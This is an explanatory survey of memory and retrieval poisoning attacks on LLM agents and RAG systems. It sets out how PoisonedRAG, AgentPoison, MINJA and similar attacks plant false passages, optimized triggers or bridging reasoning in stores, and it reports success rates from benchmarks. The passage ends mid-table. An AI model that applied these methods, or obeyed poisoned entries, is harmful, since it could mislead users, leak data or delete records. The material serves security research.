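# Memory and Retrieval Poisoning Attacks on LLM Agents

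## How agents store and retrieve information, and how it can be corrupted

A large language model (LLM) produces text from the weights it acquired in training and the text it is given, called its context. The weights stay fixed after training and the context can hold only a limited amount of text, so developers connect models to outside stores of information. An LLM agent is a program in which a model also uses tools, for instance to read email, search the web or run code. Many agents look things up in document collections, and many keep records of their past work. In a memory or retrieval poisoning attack, an attacker gets a false or harmful entry into one of these stores, and the entry influences what the agent says or does when the agent later retrieves it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure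 and Amazon Bedrock.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory that acts on the claim may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save it as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

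### Looking up documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches relevant texts and gives them to a language model as context for its answer. The collection it searches, such as a company's manuals or an encyclopedia, is called the retrieval corpus. The operator splits these documents into passages in advance and runs them through an embedding model. The model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A vector database stores the embeddings.

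When a query comes in, a component called the retriever embeds it as well and scores the stored texts against it:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Q is the query and T is a stored text. The functions f_Q and f_T are the embedding models for queries and texts (often a single model does both), and Sim measures how similar the two resulting lists of numbers are. A common choice is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever then passes the k highest-scoring texts, the top-k, to the LLM, which generates an answer from them and the query.

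An example with two-number embeddings shows how an added text can displace a stored one, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose the query is at (0.6, 0.8) and three stored texts are at (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their scores are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, so with k = 2 the model receives the first two. If someone adds a text at (0.6, 0.8), it scores 1.00 and ranks first, and the model no longer receives the text that scored 0.80.

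That calculation does not depend on whether a text is true or who wrote it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a security survey, therefore expresses the attacker's task as an optimization problem: among all documents that contain the harmful content, find the one with the highest total cosine similarity to the target queries. The survey claims that such a document is guaranteed a place in the top-k, which is too strong, because its rank also depends on how many legitimate texts there are and how close they lie to the queries. Even if the document is retrieved, the attack works only if the model accepts its content as true.

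### Long-term memory

An agent's short-term memory is the content of its current session and is lost when the session ends. Its long-term memory is the records it keeps between sessions. Dash and colleagues define a memory system as a persistent store S, a write function W that turns context into an update of the store, and a retrieval function R that takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries.

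The contents of an agent's memory can be divided into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a client's payment terms. Experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes, so that the agent can repeat what worked. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, such as the steps for preparing and sending monthly invoices. Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory a higher-impact target than factual memory because a false procedure directly governs the agent's steps, while a false fact has to pass through the model's reasoning before it does harm.

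Yang and colleagues describe the working of such an agent as a cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing. At the start of session t, the agent fetches context from the memory left by the previous session, using the user's request as the query:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the request, M the state of memory and ρ the retrieval mechanism, which may be a plain top-k search or something more elaborate. The software joins the retrieved text to the request, and the agent does its work. Afterwards the memory system updates itself from the record of the session, τₜ:

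Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The update U covers whatever a given system does at this point, such as extracting facts, linking notes, merging entries, or building a graph of relations. The record τₜ includes everything the agent's tools returned, so it contains the email about invoices. The system may store the email's text like anything else from the session, and from the next session on, that text can come back as part of cₜ.

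Experience memory lets an agent's past behavior shape its later behavior more directly. *MemoryGraft* (2025) examines a design in which each record pairs a past request with the reasoning the agent followed. The retriever ranks records by both shared words and embedding similarity, and the agent imitates the procedures it finds, assuming they are sound. If the new task is judged a success, the agent adds its record to the store.

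Agents also differ in when they retrieve saved memory. Some load all of it into the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) at the start of every session, while others search it only when the model calls a search tool. If an agent loads everything, a false entry reaches the model even if it isn't worded to match a search.

A retrieval corpus differs from long-term memory mainly in who writes it. People usually fill a corpus, while an agent fills much of its own memory from material that includes web pages, emails and files by strangers. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking provenance, the record of where a stored entry came from. When an agent retrieves text that came from a stranger's email, it can therefore look just like text the user typed.

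### Neighboring attacks

Poisoning is an older word in machine learning, where it usually refers to training data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, a book-length survey, formalize that case. An attacker alters part of a training set D, giving D′, and training then finds the weights that minimize the loss on the altered data:

θ* = argmin L(D′; θ)

The harm from training-data poisoning can be measured by the distance between the poisoned weights θ* and the weights that clean data would have produced. Retrieval poisoning and memory poisoning leave the weights unchanged and alter only the text the model reads. An operator can therefore remove the poison without retraining, provided that someone finds the entry and the agent has not copied it into other entries, which Yang and colleagues track as propagation. Replacing the model with a newer one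 does not remove the entry.

Research on poisoned model weights and research on poisoned stores both use the terms "backdoor" and "trigger", which can cause confusion. A trigger is a word or phrase that activates something planted earlier. In a model with poisoned weights, it sets off behavior learned in training, while in a poisoned store it is meant to make the retriever fetch the planted entry. In both cases the system behaves normally until the trigger appears.

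Memory poisoning is more closely related to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The effect of a prompt injection usually ends with the session, so an attacker who wants to repeat it must get the agent to read the text again. With memory poisoning, a single successful write to memory can affect later sessions.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much memory poisoning differs from prompt injection. Yang and colleagues treat memory as an amplifier of prompt injection, in which the same hidden instruction arrives by the same route but lasts longer. Dash and colleagues call the two fundamentally different, because a poisoned memory need not begin as an instruction. For example, a document can state a plausible but false company policy, which the agent saves because it looks useful. The invoice email fits the first description and the false policy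 fits the second, so prompt injection is best seen as one of several ways to poison memory. This matters for defense because a filter that looks for hidden commands could catch the email but would find very little to flag in the policy document.

### Where the threat sits in a wider classification

Liu and colleagues divide threats to agents into intrinsic ones, which target the agent's language model or its perception and action modules, and extrinsic ones, which arise when the agent interacts with its memory, its environment or other agents. They class attacks on stored information as extrinsic, under agent-memory interaction threats.

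The project's companion reading list, FoundationAgents' *Awesome-Foundation-Agents*, lists seven works there: AgentPoison, PoisonedRAG, ConfusedPilot, BadRAG, TrojanRAG, *Machine against the RAG* and *Whispers in Grammars*. Their attacks differ. PoisonedRAG corrupts a RAG system's knowledge, while *Machine against the RAG* plants "blocker" documents that jam the system. *Whispers in Grammars* puts a backdoor into the retrieval system itself, an attack close to training-data poisoning.

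The categories overlap. Liu and colleagues also mention poisoned knowledge bases and compromised retrieval as examples of data poisoning in their chapter on intrinsic threats, and the reading list includes AgentPoison under both categories. It is clearer to divide attacks by whether they change the model's weights.

The survey leaves much open. In its first version (March 2025), the section on agent-memory threats fills less than one page of about 190. Its reading list puts all seven works under one sub-heading, retrieval-augmented generation, and has no sub-heading for false memories that an agent writes itself. For poisoning in general, the survey suggests that future work explore external knowledge and combinations of models, but external knowledge is little help when the attacker has corrupted it. Liu and colleagues last revised the survey in August 2025, before the 2026 benchmarks that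 follow a poisoned entry from one session to the next, MPBench and MemoryDojo.

### What the attacker can reach

Published attacks start from very different assumptions about access, and their success rates mean little without them. Three levels cover most of the work.

PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison use direct insertion, in which the attacker places finished entries in the store. Dash and colleagues consider direct access to an agent's memory a strong assumption for real deployments. That is true of a private memory, which the attacker would first have to break into, but the assumption is reasonable for a corpus gathered from pages that anyone can edit.

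An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory through ordinary use, by talking to the agent as any user would and having it store the malicious content. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of agent memory, reports that attackers without back-end privileges can get malicious records stored by sending queries and observing the replies. The attack in *InjecMEM* (2026) needs only one interaction and no ability to read or edit the store. However, the victim's requests must draw on the memory that the attacker's session wrote to, so the attacker needs either a store that several users share or a chance to use the victim's own agent.

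The weakest attacker, like the sender of the invoice email, controls only outside content such as a web page, a document, an email or a tool's output. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see or change the memory, alter the system prompt, pose as the user or observe the agent's reasoning, and who does not know which model is running. They exclude shared stores and privileged access, which they treat as separate, stronger threats. Yang and colleagues assume similarly limited access, with an attacker who adds text to one tool result, once, and does nothing afterwards.

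An attacker's knowledge of a memory system is separate from their access to it. Yang and colleagues also test text that an optimizer has tuned to the specific target system in a practice environment. This attacker has prepared much more but still controls only one tool result.

### Three things that "success" can mean

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) divides the operation of a memory module into three stages: write, retrieve and apply. An attack can fail at any stage, so success is measured separately at each. Write success means the poisoned content is in the store. Retrieval success means a later query fetched it. Behavioral success means it changed what the agent did. In the invoice case, the agent might save the false preference but never retrieve it, or retrieve it while preparing an invoice but disregard it.

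Not every study has to measure all three outcomes: whether a malicious entry is written to memory, whether it is retrieved, and whether it changes the agent's behavior. If the attacker inserts entries directly, they are already in memory, so only retrieval and behavior need to be measured. If the agent loads its whole memory at the start of a session, every stored entry is retrieved, so retrieval doesn't need to be measured separately.

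MemoryDojo and MPBench, the benchmark of Dash and colleagues, both use "RSR" for retrieval success rate, but it counts retrieved poison in MemoryDojo and changed behavior in MPBench.

| Measure | MPBench (Dash and colleagues) | MemoryDojo (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Write success | ASR: share of all test cases in which the store holds the attacker's instruction | ISR: share of all runs in which the store holds some or all of the poison |
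| Retrieval success | No separate figure | **RSR**: share of later sessions in which the retrieved text contains poison |
| Behavioral success | **RSR**: share of successful writes after which the agent follows the instruction in a later session | BR: share of runs in which the attacker's aim comes about at least once; BRT: share of later tasks in which it does |

Papers also define attack success rate (ASR) differently. In MPBench, it measures how often the write to memory succeeds, while Yang and colleagues use it for attacks that work in the same session in which the poison arrives.

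The denominators differ too. MPBench computes RSR only over successful writes. If 60 of 100 attempts put the instruction into memory and 30 of those 60 later change the agent's behavior, ASR is 60% and RSR is 50%, but the full attack worked in only 30 of 100 attempts. MemoryDojo counts every session after the poison arrives, even in runs where the poison never reached the store. If the poison arrives in the first of eleven sessions, appears in the retrieved text of four later ones, and the agent acts on it in one, the run adds four out of ten to RSR and one out of ten to BRT, and counts as a full success for BR.

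## Attacks that insert entries directly into the store

PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison, both from 2024, are the direct-insertion attacks that later researchers most often use for comparison. The models they targeted are now old, and retests from 2026 show mixed results on how well the findings carry over to newer ones.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who chooses a question Q and a false answer R, and wants a RAG system to answer R whenever someone asks Q. For example, Q could be "Who runs OpenAI?" and R could be "Tim Cook". The attacker can add N texts per question to the corpus but cannot read the corpus or query the language model. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the retriever either.

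Write D for the corpus, Γ for the added texts and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) for the k texts that the retriever returns. The attacker wants

LLM(Q, E(Q; D ∪ Γ)) = R

for as many target questions as possible. The model sees the corpus only through the k retrieved texts, so a planted text P can affect the answer only if it is one of them. This is the retrieval condition, P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ). The model must then answer R. Since the attacker doesn't know which genuine texts will appear beside P, Zou and colleagues require something the attacker can test in advance, namely that a model answers R when P is its only context. They call this the generation condition.

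A single piece of text may struggle to meet both conditions. A copy of the question would score very high with the retriever, but it contains no answer. A passage asserting the false answer may convince the model and still score below the genuine passages. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text from two parts:

P = S ⊕ I

The symbol ⊕ means joining texts end to end. I states the false answer, and S raises the similarity score. To produce I, the attacker prompts a language model for a passage of about 30 words, checks whether a model given only this passage answers R, and tries again if it does not. With GPT-4, this took one to three attempts on average.

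The black-box attacker uses the question itself as S (S = Q), since no other text is closer to it in meaning. Adding I shifts the embedding, but I is about the same subject, so the joined text stays close to the query. S also doesn't weaken I, because a question asserts nothing. This closeness isn't guaranteed, since some retrievers embed queries and documents with different models. On the Natural Questions dataset, however, the attack succeeded 95% to 97% of the time with each of the three retrievers that Zou and colleagues tried. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can tune S further, but on that dataset this left behavioral success at 97%.

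Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three question sets, each with its own corpus: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts from several passages) and MS-MARCO (which draws its corpus from web pages). They picked 100 target questions from each set, planted five texts per question, set k to 5 and tested eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2. An attack counted as a success if the false answer appeared in the model's reply. On Natural Questions with PaLM 2, the success rate was 97%. Across all eight models and three datasets, the black-box attack succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time.

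The Natural Questions corpus holds 2,681,468 texts, so five planted texts amount to about two per million, and someone browsing the corpus would almost never find them. Their rarity gives almost no protection against the attack, though. On average, 96% of the planted texts were retrieved for the target question, so they filled 4.8 of the 5 slots for text passed to the model.

Zou and colleagues also planted each part alone. N and k are both 5, so the retrieval figures below are also the share of the five slots that planted texts filled.

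| Planted text | Natural Questions: retrieval / behavior | HotpotQA: retrieval / behavior | MS-MARCO: retrieval / behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (S) | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| False passage only (I) | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| Both (S ⊕ I) | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

The question alone (S) fills every retrieval slot but almost never changes the answer. The false passage alone (I) often changes the answer, but on two of the datasets the retriever misses more than half of the copies. On HotpotQA, S adds nothing because the false passage already resembles the question closely enough to be retrieved, so it meets both conditions by itself.

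Success also depends on how many of the five retrieved texts are planted. When Zou and colleagues fixed that number at one, two, three, four and five, behavioral success on Natural Questions was 48%, 76%, 84%, 90% and 100%, respectively. Much of the attack's strength therefore comes from displacing genuine texts. Of 1,000 non-target questions, only 0.3% retrieved a planted text, and none of the answers changed.

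The success measure is somewhat generous because it only checks whether the reply contains the text of the false answer. It counted as a success a reply in which GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and then named the real composer, Andrew Lloyd Webber. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) likewise separates replies that mention the attacker's answer from replies that endorse it, and finds that the choice of criterion can change which defense looks best.

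### AgentPoison

AgentPoison, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), targets agents and uses a trigger instead of a fixed question. The attacker can add a few entries to the agent's memory or knowledge base and has full access to its embedding model. Each planted entry looks like a record of past work and pairs an ordinary request containing the trigger with the action the attacker wants. If a later request contains the trigger, the retriever should return these records and the agent should imitate them.

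Most of the attacker's effort goes into finding a good trigger. Let x be the trigger and q ⊕ x a request q with the trigger in it. The search minimizes

L_uni(x) + λ · L_cpt(x), subject to L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh

where λ is a weight and the two η are limits. The four terms do different jobs:

- **Uniqueness (L_uni).** The attacker groups the embeddings of the ordinary entries into clusters and takes the average distance from the triggered requests to the cluster centers, with a minus sign. Minimizing the term moves triggered requests far away from everything the store normally holds.
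- **Compactness (L_cpt).** This is the average distance of triggered requests from their own mean. Minimizing it draws requests on different subjects close together, so that a handful of planted entries is near all of them.
- **Target (L_tar).** This is minus the probability that the model takes the attacker's action once it has the triggered request and the retrieved entries.
- **Coherence (L_coh).** This measures how improbable the triggered request is as ordinary text, according to the small model GPT-2. It keeps the trigger from turning into a string of random characters.

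The search starts from phrases that a language model wrote for the agent's task. It then replaces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, looking for replacements that improve the first two terms and keep the others within their limits.

A small example shows why the planted records have little effect on normal requests. Suppose the agent's ordinary records have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the planted records are at (0, −1). A triggered request at (0, −1) has a cosine similarity of 1.00 with the planted records and of 0 and −0.60 with the ordinary ones. A normal request at (1, 0) scores 1.00 and 0.80 against the ordinary records and 0 against the planted ones, so the retriever returns the ordinary records. In the experiments, accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by an average of 0.74%. Without the uniqueness term, retrieval success on a driving agent fell from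 80.0% to 57.4%.

Chen and colleagues attacked three agents. Agent-Driver plans the movements of a self-driving car, and EHRAgent works with electronic health records. The third, a ReAct agent, alternates between reasoning and searching, and it answered questions from StrategyQA that require several steps of common-sense reasoning. The researchers ran each agent with two language models and two types of retriever, and the ranges below cover those four combinations.

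| | Agent-Driver | ReAct on StrategyQA | EHRAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Sudden stop that takes the car off its safe path | Wrong or unhelpful answer | Deletion of patient data |
| Entries in the store | About 23,000 | About 10,000 | About 700 |
| Planted entries | 20 (0.09%) | 4 (0.04%) | 2 (0.29%) |
| Retrieval success | 78–84% | 58–67% | 97–100% |
| Behavioral success, end to end | 55–60% | 59–73% | 54–69% |

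In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report an average attack success rate of over 80% with a poison rate below 0.1%. The first figure matches the paper's 81.2% average for retrieval success. The average end-to-end success rate, which counts cases where the attack had its intended effect, is 62.6%. The poison rate is below 0.1% for two of the agents, but EHRAgent's memory held two planted records among about 700, nearly three times that limit. EHRAgent originally started with only four records, and the researchers enlarged its memory because almost every attack worked on a store that small. A newly installed agent with a short history may therefore be the easiest to poison.

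They count a retrieval as successful only if every retrieved entry was planted. They also report 62.0% retrieval success with a single planted entry, which is possible under that definition only if the agent retrieves one entry at a time.

The end-to-end figures for StrategyQA overstate AgentPoison's effect, because any wrong or unhelpful answer counts as a success and the agent was right only 47.5% to 66.7% of the time without an attack. In one setting, BadChain, an older attack that Chen and colleagues ran for comparison, scored 45.1% end to end even though its poison filled the retrieved entries in only 1.2% of cases and never produced the target action. The unattacked agent was wrong 49% of the time in that setting. AgentPoison scored 72.5% there, and perhaps a third of that score, possibly more, comes from questions the agent would have missed anyway.

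To attack the driving agent, Chen and colleagues planted genuine examples in which stopping was the right decision, with the trigger added so that the agent would associate it with stopping. A reviewer who checked each planted record would find that its action was sensible.

### Variants

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, limit the attacker to one planted text per question. They argue that PoisonedRAG works only if planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that support the correct answer. This is overstated, given the 48% success with one planted text in five, but having fewer planted texts does weaken the attack. Limited to one text, PoisonedRAG reached 69% behavioral success on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, while their own attack, CorruptRAG, reached 97%. CorruptRAG's text states the correct answer and calls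 it outdated before giving the false one. This discredits the genuine passages retrieved with it, so the attack doesn't need to displace them. The attacker has to know the correct answer in advance, which is rarely difficult.

BadRAG widens the range of questions that an attack can affect to include many that the attacker never saw. The attacker tunes one set of passages so that the retriever returns them only for queries containing a trigger, which can be ordinary words about some topic.

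TrojanRAG corrupts the retriever instead of relying on the wording of the planted text. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes this kind of attack as poisoning the data used to fine-tune the retriever, so that it returns instructions the attacker chose. Zou and colleagues point out that this is hard if the operator uses a retriever released by a large company. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) applies a corrupted retriever to agents that write their own search queries. The corrupted retriever can suppress supporting evidence, return one chosen document repeatedly, or prolong the search. The chosen document can already be in the corpus, in which case the attacker needs no write access and an operator who inspects the corpus will find nothing new.

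Other attacks aim to stop the system from answering. *Machine against the RAG* describes blocker documents that lead the model to reply that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe. According to *Needle-in-RAG*, one such document can reliably cause refusals for the targeted queries. The attacker does not have to make a false claim believable, and a user may well mistake the refusal for ordinary caution.

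### Who writes the entry and who supplies the trigger

Zou and colleagues expect attackers to get texts into a corpus through Wikipedia edits, fake news sites or company insiders, and they cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They tested their attack by adding texts to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages, and got 95% behavioral success on the Natural Questions targets. This shows that the attack works at Wikipedia's scale, but not that the texts would survive on the live site, where editors would easily spot a passage that opens with a question and contradicts the rest of the article.

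AgentPoison's targets include private stores, such as a car's driving records and a hospital agent's memory. An intruder who can write to these stores may have more direct ways to do harm. Chen and colleagues justify assuming write access by citing memory hosted by an outside retrieval service and unverified knowledge bases. These cases exist, but they are narrower than the general claim that agents with memory are vulnerable to the attack. Attackers without write access must get the agent to write the entry for them.

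AgentPoison also requires the trigger to appear in the request, and Chen and colleagues do not settle who puts it there. A victim is unlikely to type it by chance, because the optimized triggers are odd phrases even with the coherence term. An attacker could type it only with user access to the agent, and would mostly affect their own session unless the agent acts on something shared, such as a patient database. The most plausible route is probably text included from elsewhere, such as a template or pasted document that the attacker has prepared. The trigger does not always need its exact wording, since retrieval success on the driving agent was still 66% after a rephrasing.

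PoisonedRAG needs no separate trigger because the user's own question serves as one. The attacker has to guess roughly what people will ask, but not the exact wording. When GPT-4 rephrased the target questions, behavioral success on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%.

### Newer models and more complex systems

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, reran PoisonedRAG on six models, from LLaMA-2 to the 2025 models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. With a plain retriever, behavioral success was 84% to 93%, and the newer models were not consistently more resistant than the older ones. Stronger models are apparently still easy to mislead when they rely on retrieved text.

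The surrounding software made a far larger difference. Many systems split documents into passages, or chunks, and pass the retrieved chunks to a reranker, a second model that reads each one together with the query and reorders them. With both steps in place, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to between 12% and 17%. Nie and colleagues explain that chunking can separate the parts of a planted text, and that rerankers rank passages higher when they answer the question on their own. *Confundo* (2026) similarly notes that real systems do not index documents word for word.

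The size of that drop may depend on how Nie and colleagues built their version of the poisoned documents. An original PoisonedRAG text is a question plus about 30 words, or roughly 250 characters, so it would fit whole into the largest of their chunks, which were 128, 256 and 512 characters. It also answers the question directly, which is what a reranker is supposed to reward. The full system gave little protection against their own attack, which they tuned to survive chunking and reranking and which succeeded 89% to 96% of the time.

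The retest also raises the question of what counts as a successful attack. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions and a plain retriever, 88% of replies matched the attacker's answer and 33% contained the correct one. If both figures cover the same questions, at least 21% of replies contained both answers, and a reader might have noticed the conflict.

Agents that search repeatedly are harder to steer toward a chosen answer. They write their own queries, so a planted copy of the user's question may no longer be the closest match, and they can look for more evidence when a result seems odd. Zou and colleagues (2024) saw some of this resistance in a ReAct agent, against which PoisonedRAG's behavioral success was 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on two agent designs with four models from 2024 and 2025. The attacker's reply appeared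 in only 0% to 10% of cases, even though the planted texts were fitted to the agents' own search queries.

That figure is not directly comparable with the original 97%. Choi and colleagues used one fixed harmful reply as the target for every question, and a model may be more likely to reject such a reply than a plausible wrong name or date. The poison also made answers less accurate when it failed to produce the target. Accuracy dropped in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, for instance from 68% to 44% for the Qwen2.5 agent on HotpotQA.

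*SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that search in several steps, argues the opposite, because each additional retrieval is another chance to encounter planted text. Both effects are probably real, and which one dominates depends on whether the planted texts work together. An agent that can recover from one misleading document can still be misled by a linked series. In Choi and colleagues' own attack, each planted document prompts the agent to search for the next, and the attack produced the harmful reply in 23% to 78% of cases.

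## Attacks in which the agent writes the false memory itself

An attacker who uses ordinary requests, or outside content that the agent reads, depends on the agent to save the false entry. The agent and its software decide what to keep and how to word it, so the attacker can no longer assume the write will succeed.

### MINJA and shared memory

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced the MINJA attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the replies. The agent has an experience memory and imitates the reasoning saved with similar past requests. All users share this memory, so a record from the attacker's session can become an example in another user's session.

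Suppose hospital staff use such an agent to look up patient data, and the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and appends a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B.
2. The agent accepts the explanation, so its reasoning begins with a statement linking A to B, which Dong and colleagues call a bridging step. The agent saves the question and the reasoning together.
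3. The attacker asks similar questions, each with a little less of the explanation. The agent retrieves its own earlier records as examples and keeps producing the link, even after the explanation is gone.

The final record pairs a normal question with the wrong reasoning. The question resembles one staff would ask, so the retriever ranks the record highly when someone asks about patient A.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a medical agent with two hospital databases (MIMIC-III and eICU), a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. The agents ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each pair of terms to swap, they mixed 10 or 15 attack requests with 30 or 50 unrelated ones. On average, the agents produced the attacker's reasoning for 98.2% of the attack requests and for 76.8% of the victims' later requests. The second figure, which measures behavioral success, ranged from 57.0% for swapped patients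 in MIMIC-III to 98.9% for swapped products on the GPT-4o shopping agent.

The 98.2% can be read as the rate of successful memory writes only because these agents save almost everything. The medical and question-answering agents keep every record. The shopping agent keeps only sessions that the user judges to have gone well, so attackers can approve their own sessions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, object that many real memory systems extract a few facts from a conversation and rewrite them, which can destroy a planted record. Their attack on such systems puts the trigger and the false claim in one statement so that the system keeps them together. It also makes the trigger resemble a name, because rewriting tends to preserve names. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of cases. Wang and colleagues also point to shared memories in commercial products, such as Anthropic's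 Claude Tag, an agent that builds context for a whole Slack channel.

### Whether legitimate memories weaken the attack

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) re-examined MINJA in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using a medical agent that retrieved three records per request. When the memory started empty, the behavioral success rate was 62% with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim patient, the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%.

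Attack success rose back to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records. Six legitimate records plus four poisoned ones from the four attack requests make ten, so the agent was probably retrieving most or all of its memory. Success was still well below the empty-memory figures, which suggests that correct examples help even when poisoned ones appear beside them.

However, Sunil and colleagues ran a weaker attack than the original MINJA. They used two to four attack requests instead of 15, and only one pair of patients. The sample requests they print still contain the false explanation, which MINJA removes by the end of its attack. Their agent also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so any leftover explanation made a poisoned record less similar to a normal question.

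When Dong and colleagues increased the number of legitimate requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate at swapping patients in MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate for swapping medications in eICU fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and the rate against the shopping agent barely changed. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar across patients, so legitimate records easily outrank the poisoned ones. Sunil and colleagues expect the millions of records in a real hospital system to make the attack very difficult, but Dong and colleagues' results suggest that a large store protects a request only if it holds many legitimate records similar to that request.

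### Four routes from outside content into memory

An attacker who is not a user has to rely on content that the agent reads while working. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier attack of this kind that worked only if the agent stored the same payload hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would prevent it. More recent attacks work even if the agent reads the content only once.

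Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which such content can enter long-term memory:

- **Explicit instruction.** The content tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves it as told.
- **Standing save policy.** The system prompt tells the agent to keep whatever seems relevant or important, and the model judges that the content qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When the context fills up or the session ends, the agent summarizes its history and saves the summary. A claim that appears several times looks important and is more likely to survive. An attacker can also make the content long enough to set off compaction.
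- **Turning experience into a skill.** The agent converts a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any step the attacker introduced. Some agents later revise their skills and treat every step that ran without an error as sound, which can entrench the bad step.

An attacker can dictate the entry with an explicit instruction, but in the other three channels the model selects what to write, so the attacker has to supply content that the model will save.

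Dash and colleagues built six classes of attack on these channels and sorted them by whether the content shows visible signs of manipulation, such as commands or suspicious repetition. Entries without these signs, such as a false company policy, a made-up record of a past success or an extra step in a workflow, can look entirely legitimate, and detectors built for prompt injection miss more of them.

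The MPBench benchmark contains 3,240 cases involving files, web pages, email, calendars, Slack, code and skills. The researchers ran it on two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, another model checked whether the memory contained the attacker's instruction. The agent then received a related request in a new session, to test whether it would follow that instruction. MPBench counts behavioral success only among successful writes, so multiplying the behavioral success rate by the write success rate gives the share of all attempts that succeeded at both steps.

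| Attack class | OpenClaw: write × behavior = full attack | HERMES: write × behavior = full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% × 44.23% ≈ 8% | 42.67% × 86.33% ≈ 37% |
| Conditional command, which takes effect when the user gives a common reply | 67.89% × 13.79% ≈ 9% | 76.00% × 92.76% ≈ 70% |
| Repetition that survives compaction | 45.10% × 11.31% ≈ 5% | 85.17% × 69.86% ≈ 60% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% × 5.93% ≈ 0.5% | 64.50% × 42.12% ≈ 27% |
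| False record of a past success | 31.67% × 11.72% ≈ 4% | 73.33% × 35.45% ≈ 26% |
| False step in a skill | Channel not supported | 58.33% × 61.67% ≈ 36% |

Averaged across the attack classes, the full attack worked in about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it.

OpenClaw saved conditional commands nearly as often as HERMES did but rarely acted on them later, because the two agents load memory differently. HERMES copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is always in the model's context. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

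OpenClaw saved 8% of plausible false facts to memory, while HERMES saved 65%. HERMES has a more permissive save policy and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. These choices help an agent remember useful things over long projects but also make it easier to poison.

Results with other models may differ. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers also placed the content directly in the agent's context, instead of having the agent fetch it, and labeled it as untrusted. The label may have made both agents more cautious than they would be in normal use.

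### Persistence and propagation over many sessions

MPBench checks one later session, while MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, follows the poison through a long series of tasks and compares five memory systems. Its 155 multi-session trajectories consist of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Of these, 93 use tasks from a single domain, and 31 mix the four domains over as many as 60 sessions. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed sequences but each start with about 48 earlier conversations already in memory. The attacker's aims include sending a particular email, transferring $10 and recommending a certain hotel.

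The table gives results for the single-domain trajectories with GPT-5.6-Luna and a payload not tuned by an optimizer. The poison arrived in the first session.

| Memory system | What it supplies to the agent | Write success | Retrieval success | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on past sessions | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | Facts from a graph of relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
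| Letta | Core memory that is always loaded, plus search results | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
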